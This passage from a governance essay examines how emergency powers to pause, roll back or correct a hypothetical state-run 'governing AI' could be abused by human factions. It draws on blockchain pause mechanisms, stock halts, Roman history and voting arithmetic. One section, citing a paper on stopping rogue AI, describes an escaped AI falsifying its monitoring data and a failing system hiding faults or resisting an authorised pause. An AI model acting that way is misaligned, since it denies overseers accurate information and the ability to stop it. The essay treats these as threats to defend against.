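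Within each kind of stop, the corrector can act narrowly or broadly. In *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that an operator could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one network address or many. Broader action may cause more collateral damage, so they suggest that officials ask where the incident comes from, what would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to verify that it worked. Stopping an AI agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may still require several broad measures at once.

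Some evidence suggests that narrow action need not be less effective than broad action. Elem and Talmon compared 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. Those aimed at particular accounts or features had a median containment success of 25.8 per cent, against 10.0 per cent for those that affected a whole protocol or network, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 114. The average success rates were much closer, at 43.5 and 40.4 per cent. Responders may also choose narrow measures when they already understand the problem, which would make those measures look more effective than they are.

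A narrow stop can also be bypassed. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's account within two hours, but the suspect still got 78.5 per cent of the funds out by signing approvals that let another account move them.

### Choosing which version to restore

Restoring an earlier version gives the system no goal that it has not had before, but whoever picks the version can use that choice for their own benefit. Suppose that in April the governing AI began reporting contacts between ministers and bidders. If the grid office restores the March version, the reports stop, and the minister gets something that the legislature would have refused him. An old version may also contain a security hole that engineers have since closed. Forcing a computer system back to an older, weaker mode is called a downgrade attack, and a staged emergency could achieve the same thing lawfully.

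For a decade, blockchain communities have argued about whether to rewrite their transaction records. In 2016 a thief drained The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and most of the community agreed to alter the shared record so that investors could recover their money. A minority refused and kept the original record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. In December 2025, after a vote, Gnosis Chain changed its rules to recover $9.4 million. Elem and Talmon observe that people may welcome such a step as protection, but that it still raises worries about revising history and setting a precedent. Flow, another blockchain, avoided rolling back its record that same December. After an attacker created counterfeit tokens, its operators halted the network and then restricted only 1,060 accounts, under 0.01 per cent of the total.

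A constitution could remove most of the choice by specifying in advance which version to restore. It might require the corrector to restore the latest version that had passed the ordinary procedure and run for, say, thirty days without trouble. Laws and security repairs adopted since then would stay in force. Other institutions would hold copies and their digital fingerprints so the grid office could not substitute a version of its own.

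Going back to an earlier version works best if the designers keep the rules separate from the model that applies them. If the system learned its rules in training, going back to a model from March may bring back March's policies too. If the fault is older than the latest approved version, someone must still decide how far back to go.

### Pause guardians and trading halts

Stop-only powers already exist in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain hold and lend money. The lending protocol Compound adopted one in 2019. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm that audited the code, explains that administrators' ordinary changes would now come with at least two days' notice, so users could withdraw if they disliked a change or an administrator turned malicious. But the delay also prevented honest administrators from acting immediately against a serious bug, so Compound created a "pause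 guardian" that could instantly pause or unpause four functions.

By 2023 the role was narrower. Gauntlet (2023), a firm that advises such protocols on risk, describes guardians who could switch off new deposits, borrowing, transfers and the forced sale of collateral, but could not switch them back on without an ordinary vote. Guardians also could not stop users from withdrawing money or repaying loans, so a dishonest guardian could inconvenience users but not trap them.

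Compound later loosened the limits. According to its documentation, Compound's third version also lets the guardian pause withdrawals. The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* reports that Compound paused withdrawals from three markets as a precaution against bad debt while its members voted on new risk settings, then reopened two of them.

The committee that can pause Compound has also gained a power, which token holders must renew periodically, to cancel malicious governance proposals. Like a pause, a cancellation only stops something, but it stops the ordinary governance procedure. A committee that could pause a governing AI and cancel a proposal to restart it would control the ordinary procedure as well as the emergency one.

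Lido's *CircuitBreaker* has tighter limits. Lido is a service that pools deposits on Ethereum, and its token holders may need many days to pass a vote. The token holders assign each program to a committee, which can pause it once and then loses authority over that program until another full vote. The committee cannot set the length of the pause, end it early or move any money. It must also show that it is still active, currently at least once a year, or it loses its powers.

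Lido chose a 21-day pause to allow seven days to investigate and prepare, two five-day votes in case the first fails to reach a quorum, and a four-day wait before the result takes effect. The power in the earlier version, *GateSeal*, expired even if unused, and nobody used it in three years. Lido's record therefore provides little evidence of how such limits would hold up in a real emergency.

Lido's *LIP-28* shows how people can escape a time limit. If a GateSeal pause happens during certain governance disputes, the proposal lets a second committee extend it indefinitely, until token holders vote to end it. The exception is useful because a dispute may delay the vote. But the same six people sit on both committees. Five of them must agree to the indefinite pause, whereas Lido required three for the original one. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for another blockchain,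 leaves open how to limit and revoke emergency powers and how ordinary votes should review their use.

Stock markets have a stop-only power that ends automatically. A halt suspends trading without setting a price. According to a report published by the SEC, the US securities regulator, trading stops for fifteen minutes after a 7 per cent fall and again after a 13 per cent fall, and the market closes for the day after a 20 per cent fall. Each fifteen-minute halt can happen only once a day, so nobody can keep the market shut by triggering the same limit repeatedly.

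It is less clear that the halts calm investors. The law firm Sidley (2020) reports that on 9 March 2020 prices recovered slightly after the halt, then fell again and closed even lower. Research published by the WFE concluded that the March halts relieved pressure on the market, but the WFE represents the stock exchanges that run such halts. Many small pauses can also do harm when combined. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* recounts that on one day in August 2015, limits on individual securities triggered more than 1,000 halts across 327 funds and caused unprecedented disruption.

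### Escalators, chemical plants and trains

Closing a stock market for fifteen minutes is easier than stopping a system that people's lives depend on. Perez contrasts three kinds of machine. Pressing an escalator's red button is usually safe, so anyone may do it. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and stopping it abruptly can cause the leak that the operators wanted to prevent, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, a stopped train can endanger the one behind it. If a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a modern train, the driver gets a message and decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform.

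A governing AI that ran an electricity grid would resemble the plant and the railway more than the escalator. Even a sensible local stop can be disastrous in such a system. In July 2013 a locomotive caught fire on an oil train parked uphill from the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to keep the air brakes pressurized, and the driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

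### When the stop is the attack

The main objection to a stop-only power is that a faction that can switch off a governing AI may not need to redirect it. Where a society depends on the AI, stopping it can do as much damage as an attack, and a coup is easier in the disorder that follows.

Perez describes a hypothetical AI agent that diverts electricity to its own computers and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Even after the agent is stopped, the plants need days to recover. Stopping an AI because of a false alarm could cause a similar shortage if it had been allocating the electricity properly. Losses on this scale are realistic, since a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

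The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June also showed how little protection users may have. An article on Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, notes that British users lost access without warning and that Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for losses from such a suspension. In its example, an accountancy firm relies on an AI agent to take on new clients. The firm might tolerate a few days without the agent, but weeks or months could be disastrous.

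Stopping the system is politically dangerous because it allows the abuses that the system was preventing. While the governing AI runs, it rations electricity by known rules and reports ministers' contacts with bidders. Once it stops, officials must decide by hand which districts get electricity, and they can favour their supporters and cut off a hostile newspaper. If the pause causes blackouts, the minister has a genuine emergency and can use it to ask for troops and a curfew. He does not need to give the AI new goals if he never intends to switch it back on.

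Stopping an institution has helped a faction before, as when Hindenburg's dissolution of the Reichstag left no parliament to revoke the Fire Decree. The danger would be greater if AI systems also controlled the police or the army. Davidson thinks control of a small part of an automated force could be enough for a coup if most of the force did nothing. An emergency pause could create that condition, though this is an inference, since Davidson was not discussing pauses.

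The cryptocurrency lender MakerDAO, now called Sky, removed a module that could shut down the whole protocol and return users' collateral. Elem and Talmon attribute the removal to the risk that someone would trigger the module maliciously and to the great difficulty of unwinding everything.

A stop may also fail against the systems that most need stopping. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out six steps for dealing with an AI that has escaped control. They run from monitoring the system, through revoking its credentials and shutting down the model, to cutting off the data centre's electricity. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully do it quickly. It might also fail to stop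 the system, because data centres have backup supplies, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events, and copies of the model may be running elsewhere. A capable system could also falsify its monitoring data so that nobody realises anything is wrong.

Colgan and colleagues write about commercial models in American data centres, and a state could build better switches into its governing AI before giving it any authority. Even so, their analysis suggests that a properly working governing AI will accept an authorised pause, even one that a faction obtained by fraud, while a failing one may hide the failure or resist.

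### Caretaker mode and limits on the pause

Defenders of a stop-only power can answer much of this by making caretaker mode the normal emergency action and full shutdown a last resort. In the electricity example, power would keep flowing under the last approved rationing rules, with hospitals first. The system would award no contracts and change no priorities, but it would still publish its reasons and report to the auditor. Compound's older guardian worked similarly, since it could stop new loans but not withdrawals.

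If the governing AI is itself faulty, something else must run these services. A simpler program, a fixed rota or trained staff could do it, provided the state pays for the backup and rehearses switching to it. The Mondaq article recommends similar precautions to businesses, including manual workarounds and older models. Services are also hard to separate from policy. If a drought halves the supply of hydroelectric power during the pause, the old rationing rules may no longer work, and whoever adjusts them is making policy.

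A pause could also end automatically on a fixed date. If the legislature did nothing, the governing AI would resume in the version that the ordinary procedure last approved, so a faction could not keep it off by blocking a vote. Perez notes a comparable limit in American environmental law, which lets the regulator issue an emergency order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit is impracticable.

Aviation regulators take the opposite approach. In March 2019 the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without an end date, and each aircraft could fly again only after specified corrective work. Requiring repairs first is safer when the fault is real, because an automatic restart could bring back the rule that cut power to the hospitals. But it would let whoever certifies the repairs keep a governing AI off indefinitely. A compromise would be to first restart the functions unrelated to the alleged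 failure, and let the legislature extend the pause for the rest by an open vote.

Without a limit on repetition, a faction could declare a new emergency on the day the old one ended. Israel has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948, as Elem and Talmon point out. Lido's single-use rule would help, but the limit would have to cover the whole system. Otherwise ten committees with one 21-day pause each could act in turn and disrupt most of a government for seven months.

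Strict limits on the power to pause a system can also prevent a response to a real emergency. In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in the trading protocol Balancer. Its team could pause the newer pools of money but not the older ones, because the power to pause those had expired. For a governing AI, the law could allow a second pause by a vote of the legislature, which would be slower than the first but still possible.

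The constitution could also bar the government from taking other extraordinary measures during a pause, such as declaring martial law, dissolving the legislature, postponing an election or signing contracts that outlast the pause. France has a limited rule of this kind, which forbids its president to dissolve the National Assembly while using the exceptional powers in Article 16 of the constitution. The bar would spoil the minister's plan, because the pause would keep him from using the powers he wanted next. But a country might need martial law during a pause if it were invaded while its governing AI was failing, and an enemy might even provoke a pause to keep the government from declaring it.

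These safeguards work better when the governing AI only runs services than when it also controls force. A ban on martial law restrains only people who obey it, and a coup may succeed long before a pause ends. South Korea's legislators had to defeat Yoon's martial law within hours, whereas Lido's pause lasts three weeks. Caretaker mode also doesn't specify what an automated police force should do if soldiers surround the legislature. If the force stays in its barracks, the plotters get what they want. If protecting the legislature counts as an essential service, the system must decide whose orders are lawful at a time when humans have declared that they cannot trust its judgment.

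## The case for having a separate body declare the emergency

A stop-only power limits what a faction can gain from a false emergency. Having a separate body declare emergencies is meant to prevent a false one from taking legal effect at all. Under this arrangement, nobody who would gain power from an emergency may decide that one exists. If the energy minister in the earlier example had needed the votes of nine people with no stake in the electricity contracts, he would have had to bribe or fool most of them before the grid office could interfere with the governing AI.

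The rule concerns interests more than job titles. The minister declared the emergency and a separate grid office made the correction, but both wanted the same companies to win. H.R. 9917 does not even separate the offices, since one Secretary does both jobs. The rule would also exclude the governing AI, which might gain authority in a crisis, and the officials who run it, who might want to hide their own mistakes.

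### The Roman dictatorship

The usual model for the rule is the Roman Republic. Each year Rome elected two consuls, who could veto each other. Because these vetoes could block action in a war or a serious disturbance, Romans could place a single man, the dictator, above both consuls to deal with a specific task. The Senate usually called for a dictator and often suggested a name, and one of the consuls then appointed him.

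Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, stresses that the consul could not name himself dictator. He would also spend the emergency as the dictator's subordinate, so he had good reason to resist the appointment unless the danger was real. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, also treat this separation between consul and dictator as central to the Roman model. They emphasise that the dictator's purpose was conservative, which meant restoring the normal order and then leaving. They contrast Rome with modern democracies, which rarely use their constitutions' emergency clauses and prefer to pass special statutes. A legislature can supervise and repeal such a statute, but it looks like ordinary law and may stay in force long after the crisis.

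The Roman separation did not always work. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had just lost a naval battle, to name a dictator. He named a lowborn subordinate, who resigned amid the outrage. In 352 BC, according to the traditional account, a consul appointed a dictator ostensibly to fight a war but really to get two patricians elected as consuls, when the law reserved one of the posts for a plebeian. Historians wrote these accounts long afterwards, so the details are uncertain. If the second account is true, Rome had a manufactured emergency even though the dictator did not declare it himself, because he belonged to the same faction as the people who called for him.

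Limits on the dictator's task seem to have mattered too. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius became dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual Romans believed would ward off plague. When he began raising troops for a war instead, he had to resign, and a tribune prosecuted him the next year. Even a dictator with a military task needed the Senate's permission to draw money from the treasury.

Ackerman writes that a Roman dictator could serve for only six months, with no renewal, and that none of about ninety dictators broke this rule in three centuries. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, calls this view untenable. Citing the legal historian Marc de Wilde, he reports that six of the ninety-four recorded dictators stayed significantly longer than six months, and that no surviving source treats this as controversial. Romans seem to have expected a dictator to leave once his task was done,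 and most did. Van den Berge thinks the main restraint was *fides*, a legal, moral and religious duty of good faith. Nomi Claire Lazar's *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* describes the office as "widely cited but ill understood". She found seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government.

This correction makes Rome weaker evidence for written rules. A new constitution for a governing AI could copy a six-month limit, but not centuries of custom among a small ruling class whose members all expected to take turns in office.

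Rome stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC, when its wars moved far from the city. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after winning a civil war. No consul was in Rome to nominate him, so he had an assembly pass a law making him dictator, with no time limit, to write laws and reorganise the state. The law also gave him immunity for everything he had done or would do. He resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, to run elections, and again the following year. He became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, a few weeks before his assassination.

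Sulla and Caesar fit Machiavelli's remark about titles, because both arranged their own appointments and nobody in Rome could refuse them. Having a separate body declare the emergency can restrain people who need legal authority, but not a general whose army already controls the city.

Having two bodies also achieves little if they want the same thing. In 121 BC, instead of seeking a dictator, the Senate passed a decree urging a consul to defend the state against the reformer Gaius Gracchus and his supporters. The Senate declared the emergency and the consul used the force, but both wanted Gracchus gone.

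### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman thinks the Roman model is impractical today because it would mean replacing an experienced leader at the worst moment. He would let the executive declare an emergency and require the legislature to approve each extension by a larger majority than the last. South Africa's 1996 constitution already had a simpler version of this system, which Ackerman called the first of its kind. The table compares his steps with those in section 37 of that constitution, whose text is in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*.

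| Stage | Ackerman's proposal | South Africa's section 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The executive alone, for one week if the legislature is sitting and at most two if it is not | A declaration under an act of parliament, for up to 21 days |
| First extension | Simple majority, for two or three months | Majority of all members, for up to three months |
| Second extension | 60 per cent, for two months | 60 per cent of all members, for up to three months |
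| Third extension | 70 per cent, for two months | 60 per cent again |
| Every later extension | 80 per cent, for two months | 60 per cent again |

Under Ackerman's plan, the number of opponents needed to end the emergency in a 100-member legislature falls from 50 to 41, then 31, then 21. He expects this to restrain presidents from the start, since a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use his powers mildly. The plan also lets legislators who are afraid of looking weak vote for the emergency twice and then oppose it without seeming indifferent to the danger.

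Ackerman's proposal also addresses repeated declarations. When an emergency ends, the majority required for a new one falls back to 50 per cent in the same two-monthly steps by which it rose, so a government that has just lost a vote at 80 per cent cannot start again the next day with a bare majority. The exact figures matter less to him; he wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details".

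Ackerman was writing about terrorist attacks and the detention of suspects, so applying his plan to a governing AI is an inference, and the plan addresses only part of the problem. Rising majorities control how long an emergency lasts, but the grid office needed only one evening to rewrite the system. By the first vote, the legislature would already be getting its evidence from the rewritten system. Ackerman's plan would therefore protect a governing AI only if the emergency power were limited to stopping the AI, so that each vote decided whether to continue a pause.

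The plan is also most lenient when a staged crisis is most convincing. Ackerman accepts this because he wants the government to be able to calm the public quickly. But Brazil's Congress voted for a state of war one day after hearing about the forged Cohen Plan, and the need for a simple majority did not stop Vargas. Hungary's constitution, as Ackerman described it in 2004, required two-thirds of parliament at the start, which makes a false alarm less likely but increases the risk of missing a real emergency.

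Section 37 has other safeguards. A declaration cannot apply retroactively, the National Assembly must hold a public debate before each extension, and any competent court may rule on the declaration's validity. The section's weakness is that an extension never requires more than a 60 per cent majority. In the 1999 election the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, 26 more than it needed to extend an emergency indefinitely without opposition votes. It could not have done so after the 2024 election, when it won 159.

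A government can also avoid a strict procedure by using a laxer one. When Covid reached South Africa in March 2020, the government declared a state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act. The Act let one minister extend the declaration a month at a time without a vote in the Assembly, and the state of disaster lasted just over two years. It grants narrower powers than a state of emergency, so using it was not simply an evasion. But if a governing AI's constitution required seven votes to declare an emergency and also let the grid office make "urgent maintenance changes" by itself, a faction that wanted to rewrite the AI would call the rewrite maintenance to avoid the vote.

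### The critics

Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, make three main objections to Ackerman. They doubt that a government could work under his plan. They think it would set aside a developed body of constitutional law just when people needed it. They also object to treating an emergency as a separate episode with little bearing on later law, because remembering how officials once justified a wrong helps prevent the next one.

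Their practical objection is the most relevant to a governing AI. Ackerman explains how an emergency begins and ends, but Tribe and Gudridge found it hard to tell which powers an emergency gives the executive, or who would decide that and when. Nine honest declarers would be little protection if their vote let the corrector claim any powers it chose. The constitution would have to list the permitted actions in advance, as a stop-only rule does, and the declarers should name the action they are approving when they vote. To address the point about memory, a record of every declaration, including the rejected ones, should be kept outside the governing AI, where later declarers can consult it.

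Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, are more sceptical of legal checks in general. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that legislators and judges should defer to the executive in an emergency because they know less and act more slowly. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president more than the law does. Vermeule also criticised Ackerman directly in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), arguing roughly that politicians who panic as easily as Ackerman fears are unlikely to adopt his limits or to respect them in a crisis.

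Their argument about knowledge is a serious one when applied to a governing AI. The engineers who run the system know most about whether it has failed, and a body fully independent of them may understand very little. It would then approve whatever they told it, or refuse out of caution while a real failure continued. But deferring to the best-informed people would mean deferring to the grid office. South Korea's legislators rejected martial law without secret intelligence because they could see the state of the country for themselves, whereas a faulty rule inside a rationing system would be harder to see.

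Public opinion is a weaker restraint here than in Posner and Vermeule's examples. Voters can punish a president who abuses an emergency only if they find out and the next election is fair. A faction that controls the governing AI could interfere with both.

### The arithmetic of nine declarers

Suppose a body of nine people decides whether there is an emergency. If each member independently votes yes with probability *p*, the chance of at least *t* yes votes is the sum of C(9, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ over every *k* from *t* to 9, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. The table applies this to three invented cases. In the first, nothing is wrong and a faction has a one-in-ten chance of capturing each member. In the second, the emergency is real and each member has a nine-in-ten chance of recognising it. In the third, a staged crisis has a six-in-ten chance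 of fooling each member.

| Votes needed | Chance that the faction captures enough members | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance that a staged crisis succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 73 per cent |
| 7 of 9 | 0.000003 | 0.053 | 23 per cent |
| 9 of 9 | 0.000000001 | 0.61 | 1 per cent |

Voting protects well against capture but poorly against deception. A faction that has to bribe or threaten members one by one will almost never win over five of the nine, but a convincing forgery will usually persuade five. Requiring seven votes instead cuts the chance of a successful fraud by about two-thirds but makes missing a real emergency about sixty times as likely. Requiring all nine would nearly eliminate fraud, but it would also make the power to declare an emergency almost useless.

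A faction could combine the two methods. Suppose it controls two of the nine members, who could do nothing by themselves, and stages a crisis that fools each of the other seven with probability 0.6. It then needs only five of those seven to reach the required seven votes. Its chance of success is 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if it controlled no members.

A high threshold also makes it easier to block a declaration. If seven of nine votes are needed, a faction that benefits from a faulty governing AI has to capture only three members to keep the fault in place, compared with five members if five votes are needed. If the faction has a one in ten chance of capturing each member independently, it has about a 5 per cent chance of capturing at least three.

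Even these figures are optimistic, because the nine members, like the five overseers described earlier, may all rely on the same forged readings. If a forgery fools either all nine or none, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time whether the constitution requires five, seven or nine votes.

### Reactor trips and common-cause failure

Nuclear engineers face a version of this problem with machines. A reactor trip is an automatic emergency shutdown, which usually inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction. Several separate channels, each with its own sensor, measure a quantity such as pressure. The reactor trips when enough of them show a dangerous value, which at many plants means two out of three or two out of four.

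Suppose each channel has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 per cent chance of reporting a false one, independently of the others. A two-out-of-three system misses a real danger about 3 times in 10,000 and trips falsely just as often. A two-out-of-four system misses a real danger about 4 times in a million, but its false trips double to about 6 in 10,000. The fourth channel also lets technicians take a channel out of service for testing and still have a two-out-of-three system.

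Two out of four is a low threshold, and it suits reactors because a false trip mostly costs money, while a missed one could damage the core. For a governing AI, the right threshold depends on what the vote allows. A pause on awarding contracts does little harm if it is a mistake, so five votes of nine might be enough, or even four. A full shutdown of a system that a country depends on could do as much harm as the failure it is meant to stop, so requiring seven votes would be easier to defend.

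The benefit of extra channels shrinks quickly when one cause can disable all of them, which engineers call common-cause failure. A simple model assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures affects every channel at once. If that share is 5 per cent in the example above, the two-out-of-three system misses a real danger about 8 times in 10,000 and the two-out-of-four system about 5 times. Adding the fourth channel then cuts the risk of a miss by only about a third, compared with a factor of about seventy-five when the channels fail independently.

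Voting can even produce the wrong answer. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. Water had frozen inside two of the three sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the airflow, and both had stuck at almost the same value. The flight computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which came from the working sensor. The crew then slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection, which the stuck sensors had disabled.

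Engineers reduce this risk by using channels that work differently. A reactor can shut down automatically in response to pressure, temperature or the number of neutrons, so the danger can still be detected when a fault affects every pressure sensor. Accidental faults are still easier to defend against than a faction, which would look for an input that all the declarers rely on and forge it.

### Who could sit on the body

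A legislature is the obvious candidate. Its size makes it hard to capture, and it usually includes people who would be eager to expose the government. But it may take a day or more to assemble, and a faction that already has a majority there could get its way without an emergency. Judges are harder to dismiss and are used to weighing evidence, although the courts that ruled on Papen's takeover and the Reichstag fire took months. Engineers could understand the governing AI's logs, but many qualified engineers would have worked for its operator or would hope to.

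A mixed body of nine could combine some of these strengths. Three members might come from the courts, three from a list drawn up by opposition legislators, and three from engineers chosen by hospitals, regional governments and universities. Some members could also be drawn by lot from a large pool just before each vote, so that a faction would not know whom to bribe. They would need training beforehand, and a lottery would not protect against a forgery good enough to fool anyone.

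How members are appointed matters more than how many there are. If the same president chooses all nine, we can't treat each member as having an independent one-in-ten chance of being captured, because whatever captures one will tend to capture the rest. Different people should therefore choose different members, for single fixed terms that end in different years. Members should be barred from taking a job with the corrector or a contractor soon after their terms end. The body should also have no power to carry out a correction or to choose who does, since a resentful official can misuse an appointment, as Claudius Pulcher did.

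The rules must also cover absent members, because a faction could arrange for some to be absent. Göring helped pass the Enabling Act by leaving the imprisoned Communists out of the quorum count. If the threshold were seven-ninths of those present, soldiers could detain six members and leave only three, who might all be the faction's allies. A fixed threshold of seven votes would prevent this, but the faction could then block a declaration by detaining three members. Alternates in other cities who could vote remotely would make both tactics harder.

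### Separate evidence for the declarers

The declarers' judgment depends on the evidence they see, and giving all nine the same briefing wastes much of the benefit of having nine. In the electricity example, three members could receive readings from the grid's own meters, three could contact the hospitals directly, and three could have engineers inspect a copy of the governing AI's logs that the grid office cannot alter. All nine would record a first judgment before discussing the case, so that one confident member with forged data could not persuade the rest.

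Suppose this halves the chance, in the invented figures, that a staged crisis fools any given member, from 0.6 to 0.3. If the members still err independently, the chance of getting seven votes falls from 23 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the chance of getting five falls from 73 to 10 per cent. Better evidence therefore gives more protection than raising the threshold from five to seven, and it does not make a real emergency harder to declare. But the channels have to be separate all the way back to the source. If the hospitals learn about the power supply from a screen that the grid office controls, the second group's evidence just repeats the first's.

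Ackerman proposed oversight committees for a similar purpose. He expected the executive to hide embarrassing facts during an emergency, and he thought that requiring a larger majority for each extension would make this worse, because the government would need more votes from people whom the facts might put off. He would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the majority would choose one. The executive would have to give the committees complete and immediate access to its documents, and they would report to the whole legislature before each vote, in secret if necessary. If the president's opponents controlled the legislature, they would still run the committees, even though they held the majority.

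Committees can sometimes do this without such a rule. During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman led a well-regarded inquiry into the war effort although his own party was in power. Ackerman thinks this can't be relied on, because a governing party usually has little reason to embarrass its own leaders. The only constitution he found that addressed the problem was Ethiopia's, which sets up an inquiry board to publish the names of people arrested in an emergency and advise the legislature on whether to extend the emergency.

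The equivalent for a governing AI would be to give the opposition's own engineers permanent access to the AI's logs before anyone alleges a failure, so that they know what normal operation looks like. But opposition members have their own reasons to distort the evidence. They might deny that a real failure had occurred in order to embarrass a minister who had reported it honestly.

### Expiry dates

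An expiry date on the declaration works like the automatic end to a pause, since a faction has to win a vote to keep a false emergency going. Under the German rule for a "state of defence", as Ackerman describes it, the emergency lasts until both houses of parliament vote to end it, so the faction would only have to prevent that vote. South Africa has a strict expiry rule for military threats. According to Acts Online's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), a state of national defence lapses unless Parliament approves it within seven days, and the president must promptly tell Parliament the reasons for it.

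An expiry date does little to limit an emergency if the person who declared it can renew it. Under the American National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president announces that it continues. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years later. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Donald Trump did in March 2019 to protect his border-wall declaration. In Israel the legislature must approve each renewal, which can last up to a year, but a simple majority is enough.

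Short expiry dates also allow a better combination of thresholds, with a lower one for declaring an emergency than for renewing it. A staged crisis is likely to become less convincing as investigators check it, so the constitution could require five votes of nine for a three-day pause and seven to renew it. Suppose each member has a 0.6 chance of being fooled on the first evening and a 0.3 chance three days later. The faction then has a 73 per cent chance of getting its pause, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance of keeping it past the third day, if the second judgments are independent of the first. A real emergency that each member recognises with probability 0.9 would pass both votes about 95 per cent of the time. Ackerman's rising majorities use the same logic over months instead of days. The scheme works only if new evidence reaches the members between the two votes, and members who have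 publicly declared an emergency may be reluctant to admit that they were fooled.

A pause that ends automatically may expire before engineers have fixed a real fault. Poland's constitution allowed a president to declare an emergency for up to ninety days and parliament to extend it once, for sixty more. Ackerman criticises this because the emergency has to end even if the danger continues, and officials who still face the danger will be tempted to ignore the law. His plan instead lets a large enough majority keep renewing the emergency. But the opponents who can end it may be the faction. Once renewal requires 80 per cent, a company that profited from a faulty rule would need only 21 of 100 legislators to block renewal and bring the rule back.

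## How long to wait before acting

An expiry date limits an emergency measure only after it has taken effect. That is too late for a rewrite that takes one evening and may be impossible to undo. A verification delay is a fixed wait between the declaration and the correction, which gives people time to check whether the emergency is real. If the grid office in the earlier example had been required to wait three days before correcting the governing AI, an investigator might have found the engineer who opened the breakers in that time. But if a faulty rule had been cutting power to hospitals, patients could have died during those three days.

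### The cost of an extra hour

Let *p* be the chance that the emergency is real, *h* the harm that each hour of waiting does if it is, and *A* the loss if a fake succeeds. Suppose investigators expose fakes at a constant hourly rate *λ*, so that the chance of a fake surviving a wait of *t* hours is e^(−λt). The expected loss from waiting *t* hours is then:

p·h·t + (1 − p)·A·e^(−λt)

The first part is the harm of delaying a real correction, and it grows by p·h every hour. The second is the risk from a fake, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Waiting pays for as long as the second part falls faster than the first part rises. The two rates are equal at:

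t = (1/λ)·ln[(1 − p)·λ·A / (p·h)]

That is the best wait. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to act at once.

The figures in the table are invented to illustrate how the formula behaves. In this example, nine in ten emergencies are real, a successful fake causes a loss of 10,000 units, and *λ* is 0.1, so a fake lasts ten hours on average.

| Harm per hour of waiting | Best wait | Expected loss with that wait | Expected loss from acting at once |
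|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 hours | 51 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 24 hours | 307 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 995 | 1,000 |
| More than 111 | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For a slow failure, waiting two days removes about 95 per cent of the expected loss. For a failure that causes 100 units of loss an hour, even the best wait removes only half a per cent, which is hardly enough to justify a constitutional waiting period.

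Nobody could estimate *A* accurately for a governing AI, but errors in *A* have little effect on the best wait. Doubling *A* lengthens it by only seven hours. The rate at which investigators expose fakes matters much more. With harm at 1 unit an hour, if investigators needed an hour on average to expose a fake, the best wait would be seven hours and the expected loss about 7. If they needed a hundred hours, the best wait would be ten days and the expected loss 307. If they needed more than about 1,100 hours, the best wait would be zero, because the delay would prolong real emergencies while exposing too few fakes to make up for it.

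### The crisis an attacker would choose

A law based on the table would impose a two-day wait in mild emergencies and none in the worst ones. A faction that wanted to avoid the wait would therefore stage one of the worst emergencies. Hitler's government, for example, announced that a revolution had begun, and few people would ask a government to wait two days before responding to one.

So *p* depends on the law. It falls in the class of emergencies that the law exempts from waiting, because factions stage their fakes in that class. Suppose emergencies that do 200 units of harm an hour are exempt, and factions stage so many fakes that only half the emergencies in the class are real. The best wait for that class is now 16 hours. Each real emergency does about 3,200 units of harm in that time, but the expected loss from waiting is 2,600, compared with 5,000 from acting at once. Fakes do damage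 even when they fail, because they delay the response to real emergencies.

In the slower class, nearly every emergency is now real, possibly because the two-day wait deters people from faking one. An official who reviewed the record might conclude that the wait had never caught anyone and propose abolishing it.

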